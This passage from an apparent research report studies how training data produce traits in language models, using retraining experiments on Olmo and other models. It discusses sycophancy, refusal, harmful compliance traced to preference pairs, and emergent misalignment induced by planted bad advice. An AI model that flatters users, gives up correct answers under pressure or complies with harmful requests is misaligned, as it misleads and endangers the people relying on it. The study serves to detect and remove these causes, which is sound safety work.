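The usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that taught it have almost no gradient. Averaging over the whole document then weakens the remaining signal. Removing the 1 − *p* factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens improved several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

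### What a predictor saves

A cheap score can also reduce the number of full-scale runs. Let *y* be the trait score of a full-scale run, and let *s* be a cheap prediction for the same version of the data, such as the score of a small model trained on it. Subtracting β*s* from *y* leaves a variance of

Var(*y*) − 2β Cov(*y*, *s*) + β² Var(*s*)

This is smallest when β = Cov(*y*, *s*)/Var(*s*), and it then equals

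(1 − *r*²) Var(*y*)

where *r* is the correlation between *s* and *y*. If *r* is 0.7, about half the variance remains, so eight runs with the predictor are about as informative as 16 without it. If *r* is 0.2, as for the full-run scores above, 96 percent remains.

To estimate a source's effect on the trait, the experimenter first uses the full-scale runs to estimate the source's effect on *y* − β*s*, then adds β times its effect on *s*, which comes from small runs on many versions. If a small run takes 1/175 as much compute as a large one, training small models on all 256 versions of the worked example takes about as much compute as 1.5 large runs.

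The saving is smaller if the analysis already explains part of the variance. For sycophancy, a regression on all eight sources leaves a variance of 20, of which 4 comes from the interaction of B and D and 16 from noise. A small model can't predict the noise in a separate large run, so even if it predicted the interaction perfectly, it would save only a fifth. For refusal, the interaction of F and G accounts for 25 of the remaining 41, so the same perfect prediction would save 61 percent. The relevant *r* is therefore the correlation that remains after the regression has removed the main effects.

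A predictor that adds up one influence score per source does not help in this regression, because the eight main effects can already reproduce it exactly. Such scores are more useful when there are fewer runs than sources. The experimenter can then fit a LASSO with a smaller penalty for the sources with high scores. The comparison should also include the cost of computing the scores. Matlin and colleagues want any attribution-based method to be compared with simpler ones at the same total cost, including the cost of discovery.

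### Shared blind spots

A poor predictor makes the estimates less precise, but the full-scale runs correct its errors. As in screening, wrongly excluding a source is more dangerous than wrongly including one.

Agreement between two methods that use little compute is weak evidence if both can miss the same trait. For example, an experimenter could test insecure code on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, score the code with a probe built from that model, and wrongly conclude from both results that the code is harmless. Combining different kinds of scores helps somewhat, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind may give an incomplete picture. But scores that all come from the same small model can all miss a trait that appears only in larger models.

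Full-scale runs can reveal the problem if they vary the sources that the low-compute methods ruled out. The experimenter can, for example, train models on the recipe with and without all of those sources, as at the end of an adaptive search. With five seeds of each version, the experimenter would detect an 8-point change about 88 percent of the time.

A balanced 16-run design at full scale is more informative. The experimenter trains a small model on each of the same 16 versions and regresses *y* − β*s* on the sources. If a source clearly affects this remainder, the small model mispredicts that source's effect at full scale. With the usual noise, each estimated effect has a standard error of at least 2 points, so an 8-point error would usually be visible. The 16 pairs give only a rough estimate of *r*. An observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the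 predictor might save anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of the later runs.

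## What retraining has shown about sycophancy, refusal and other traits

Most of the designs described so far work best when a few sources cause a trait and the others have no effect. Retraining experiments on real models support this assumption for refusal but contradict it for several other traits, including one form of sycophancy.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained version of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples. These were a 1 percent sample of the SFT data for the Think version, which reasons before it answers. They measured seven habits:

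- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the positions of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit, they ranked the examples with a probe, a model judge, influence functions and a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning. They removed the top 10 percent of each ranking, retrained the adapter and measured the habit again, then repeated this with the top 25 percent. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random examples.

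Refusal was the only habit that targeted removal clearly reduced. For the other habits, removing the top-ranked 10 percent of examples generally worked no better than removing a random 10 percent, whichever ranking method was used. It is especially surprising that the retrained model told users their feelings were valid as often as before, because only about 0.2 percent of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and the cut was fifty times that size.

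The one apparent exception was probably a failed run. Removing the examples that the probe linked to ethical frameworks reduced that habit, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on the other six traits, so fine-tuning had evidently not turned it into an assistant. An experimenter who scored only one trait would have mistaken this for a successful attribution.

Rosser and Lee then trained adapters on coding problems alone, and on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits still appeared, but bold type and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase. They then added to the coding data the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, and the model began to refuse again. Both removing and adding the suspect data therefore had the expected effect on refusal.

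The mid-trained model seems to have had many of the other habits already. Its scores were hard to interpret because it gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5 percent of the time, and off-topic answers show few habits of any kind. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only the usable answers. For some habits, this closed the whole gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models. A clear gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings, which were also the three habits that training on code brought out least.

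They also repeated the removal test for two habits by fine-tuning the pretrained model directly, skipping mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better without mid-training, especially for validating feelings, as one would expect if mid-training teaches part of the habit.

The adapter gave usable answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published Think model, so the results may not hold for a fully trained assistant. Each habit had only 100 test questions, so a yes/no rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of 5 points, and the study could easily have missed small reductions.

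### The same methods on a planted cause

The ranking methods had some use. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each ranking to choose which half of the mixture to remove, then retrained.

| Ranking used for removal | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
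| Nothing removed | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and removing them eliminated the trait. But this is a much easier problem than the one in the real data. The bad examples all came from one dataset on one subject, and the trait had no other source because the ordinary conversations did not cause misalignment.

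Using influence functions left fewer bad examples in the data than comparing activations did, but the resulting model was misaligned twice as often. With 800 answers per model, the gap is too large to be measurement noise. It could come from the training seeds, or some bad examples may matter much more than others.

### Unequal influence among bad examples

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that some training examples affected misalignment much more than others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. They used 12 seeds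 for each version of the data.

The advice was also highly redundant, since a random 5 percent of it (295 examples) produced about the same rate as the full dataset. If an experimenter divided the advice into twenty equal sources, almost any one of them would produce the trait alone, and each would have a leave-one-out effect close to zero. The rate still ranged from about 20 to 60 percent depending on which 5 percent Paulo and colleagues used.

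How harmful an example looks is only a rough guide to its influence. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and influence functions did less well. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Counting the bad examples a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining.

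The influence scores did not transfer well between models either. Scores from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. These results are a reason not to use a small model from another family to decide which examples belong in which source.

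### Preference data: one trait found, another missed

Filtering has also worked on a trait that nobody had deliberately introduced. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, provided they included a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces this behavior to particular preference pairs. The method compares activations for the answers before and after preference training to find a direction that represents the change in behavior. It then ranks the training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matches that direction.

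Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 preference pairs, about 8 percent, reduced harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, instead of removing the pairs, reduced harmful answers by 78 percent. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused it, so the cause was easy to recognize.

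If the pairs' effects added up, swapping their labels would do twice as much as removing them, because it replaces a push toward compliance with an equal push away from it. The actual gain over removal was much smaller, possibly because a rate can't fall by more than 100 percent. This still makes results from swapped labels a poor estimate of what removal would do.

Goodfire also grouped the pairs by which of 20 language models had written the answers. Dropping every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84 percent. This probably removed far more data than the removal of 30,000 pairs, so the two results can't be compared fairly. If all 20 models had written equal numbers of answers, 37 percent of the pairs would involve at least one of the four. The ranking methods also produced different lists of the four worst models.

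Olmo 3 has a similar problem. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of a rise in the model's compliance with harmful requests to individual pairs in its preference data. The same analysis found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A trait this narrow almost certainly has few causes in the data.

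The same probe method did not reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3, even when Blank and colleagues used it to remove up to 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs. They also tried a second method, which scores each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic would shift a model toward the preferred answer. With Olmo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. The second method did work on another preference dataset, so the problem seems to be how the signal is spread through this one.

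The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained model's sycophancy. This cause was not visible in the individual answers, since a judge found that the preferred answers endorsed the user's stance about as often (5.9 percent) as the rejected ones (6.4 percent).

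Both studies suggest that the writer of an answer can be a better unit of analysis than the answer itself. A screening experiment could treat each writer model as a source, and might have found the cause of sycophancy in data where ranking single examples did not.

### Why filtering works for some traits

Preference data can make a cause easier to isolate. The two answers in a pair share a prompt and usually much of their style, so the model mainly learns the difference between them. In supervised data, every answer also trains the model to behave like an assistant, which alone may bring out several habits. But Olmo 3's sycophancy came from preference data and filtering still failed, so the type of data is at most part of the explanation.

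Whether training teaches a trait or only brings it out seems to matter more. Refusal was new to the mid-trained model, fine-tuning on coding problems did not produce it, and filtering reduced it. The habit of presenting both sides of a question appeared after almost any fine-tuning, and filtering affected it no more than removing examples at random did. Like refusal, validating feelings looked newly taught in a test where the mid-trained model continued a fine-tuned model's unfinished answer, but filtering could not remove it. A trait can apparently be new to the model and still have causes throughout the data.

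Examples that push in opposite directions complicate the search further. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that every behavior has a highest-scoring training example and a lowest-scoring one that pushes the other way. Finding the highest-scoring example does not explain why the lowest-scoring one failed to cancel it. In one of the paper's experiments, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on only the "safer" half of WildChat made the model safer than fine-tuning on all of it. A screening experiment that tested WildChat as a single source would therefore show a modest effect without revealing that the two halves partly offset each other.

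According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, filtering the supervised data often works surprisingly poorly for Gemini too, not only for small open models.

### Where sycophancy arises

Researchers have traced sycophancy through the stages of training more often than any other trait, and they disagree about where it begins. Yang and colleagues compared three open model families on three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was at least 92 percent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

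The 92 percent figure doesn't mean that fine-tuning created 92 percent of the trait. On the test of dropping a right answer, Olmo 3's score after fine-tuning was 95 percent of its score after preference training, but the base model scored higher than both. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would still agree with them half the time. Measured from that 50 percent baseline, Tülu 3's score after fine-tuning was 83 percent of its later score, not 92 percent. Olmo 3's was 68 percent of its final score, because reinforcement learning at the end added another 11.7 points.

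Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. Their score is how much more often the model abandons the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. This control is important because Olmo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned the verdict 46 percent of the time without any pressure.

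In Olmo 3, the score rose from 24 to 59 points by the 2,000th step of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. In Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, even though the pretraining text included some instruction-style sources. K2-Horizon already yielded to the user at its first available checkpoint.

Part of the disagreement disappears if sycophancy is two traits. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that a claim placed in the prompt influenced every base model, and did so more if it was attributed to a professor. Giving up an answer when the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" had a different origin. The base models they could test mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training gave up its answers more often than its base did.

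Even for the second trait, the results depend on the test and the model:

| Study | What the model gives up | Where the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Its own right answer to a general-knowledge question | Olmo 3: preference training (12% to 32%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Its own right answer in mathematics or medicine | Olmo 3: highest in the base model (78%), then 61% after fine-tuning and 64% after preference training |
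| Huang and Cai | A moral verdict written for it | Olmo 3: mid-training (24 to 59 points) |
| Yao and colleagues | Its own right answer to a multiple-choice question | Olmo 2: every stage from fine-tuning on; Tülu 3: fine-tuning, then a fall |

The first two rows cover the same two stages of Olmo 3, yet preference training added 20 points on the first test and 3 on the second. Blank and colleagues used questions that every model in their study got right, asked for very short answers and objected in one or two short sentences. Yang and colleagues used longer problems and wrote rebuttals of increasing strength, some with citations. An experimenter who used only the second test might not have examined the preference data.

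An average score can also hide changes in which questions make a model give in. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict which questions the released model would give in on removed 85 percent of the error left after accounting for behavior without pressure. Using another model trained from the same base removed only 19 percent. Two data versions with equal sycophancy scores may therefore produce models that give in on different questions, so the result for every prompt is worth keeping along with the average.

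### What comparing checkpoints cannot separate

A new training stage changes the data, the training method and the model's starting point at once. The jump in yielding during Olmo 3's mid-training fits the idea that instruction data cause it, but that stage also added mathematics, code and reasoning data. Testing the idea would require repeating mid-training without the instruction data.

The training method can matter as much as the training text. When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Olmo 3 on the preferred answers alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with preference training. Six other preference methods, which also contrast better and worse answers, raised it at least as much as the original method. The data's effect therefore depends on the training method, and comparing successive checkpoints cannot measure this interaction.

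An earlier training stage can also limit how large an effect a later one can show. SmolLM3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, already sided with the user 91.8 percent of the time before preference training, so preference training could raise that rate by at most about 8 points.

Google DeepMind researchers came closer to a real retraining test of the training stages. They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared the results with the released models. The two scored very similarly on a range of safety tests, including refusal of harmless requests. Reinforcement learning was evidently not needed for most of these traits, though it could still have been sufficient for some of them, like F or G in the worked example.

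When Yang and colleagues ranked datasets by how strongly they activated a sycophancy direction, the top four in every family came from supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting this direction from Olmo 3's activations lowered its sycophancy on open-ended questions by 11 points out of 100, but adding it raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points, well within the noise. The top datasets contained many named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a friendly tone. To learn whether these datasets cause sycophancy, an experimenter would have to retrain the model without them and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

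### Pilot runs before a large design

A small pilot can show whether a search for individual sources is likely to succeed. The experimenter first scores the starting model, which requires no training. If the model already shows the trait whenever it gives a usable answer, the fine-tuning data probably only bring the trait out, and the experimenter should look at an earlier stage.

The next step is to train on one source that should have nothing to do with the trait, such as coding problems, using as many examples as the full mixture contains. Training two seeds of this version and two of the full mixture takes four runs, or about $73,600 at Olmo 3's price. These runs cost a quarter as much as a 16-run design and can prevent a serious misreading of the results.

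Suppose any one of the eight sources in the worked example were enough to raise a trait by 20 points. In the original 16-run design, only the run with no sources would lack the trait. For each source, the runs without it would score 2.5 points lower on average than the runs with it, so all eight sources would seem to have the same small effect. If the experimenter avoided the empty run by reversing one source's settings, all eight effects would appear to be zero. The coding run would show the full 20-point rise, which would reveal the real pattern.

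If the unrelated source does not produce the trait, as with refusal, it is more reasonable to assume effect sparsity (that only a few sources have large effects), and a screening design is worth running. Any test that removes a suspicious group of examples still needs a control that removes the same number at random, with both repeated over several seeds. In the planted mixture, random removal alone lowered misalignment by almost 5 points.

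The experimenter should also score several versions of the trait. For sycophancy, the prompts could include a claim before the question, a bare objection, an objection that names another answer, and a neutral remark. The objection that names another answer is worth including because it can have a far stronger effect than a claim before the question. Yao and colleagues found that models with further training adopted a wrong answer on 12 to 52 percent of questions when the user suggested it beforehand, and on 61 to 100 percent when the user suggested it in reply.

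When a trait is diffuse, the experimenter can vary something other than which examples are present. For Olmo 3's sycophancy, they could use a two-by-two factorial design to vary both the model that writes the preferred answers (more or less sycophantic) and the training method (supervised or preference training). This would take only four versions of the training run and would measure how much the writing model's influence depends on the method.
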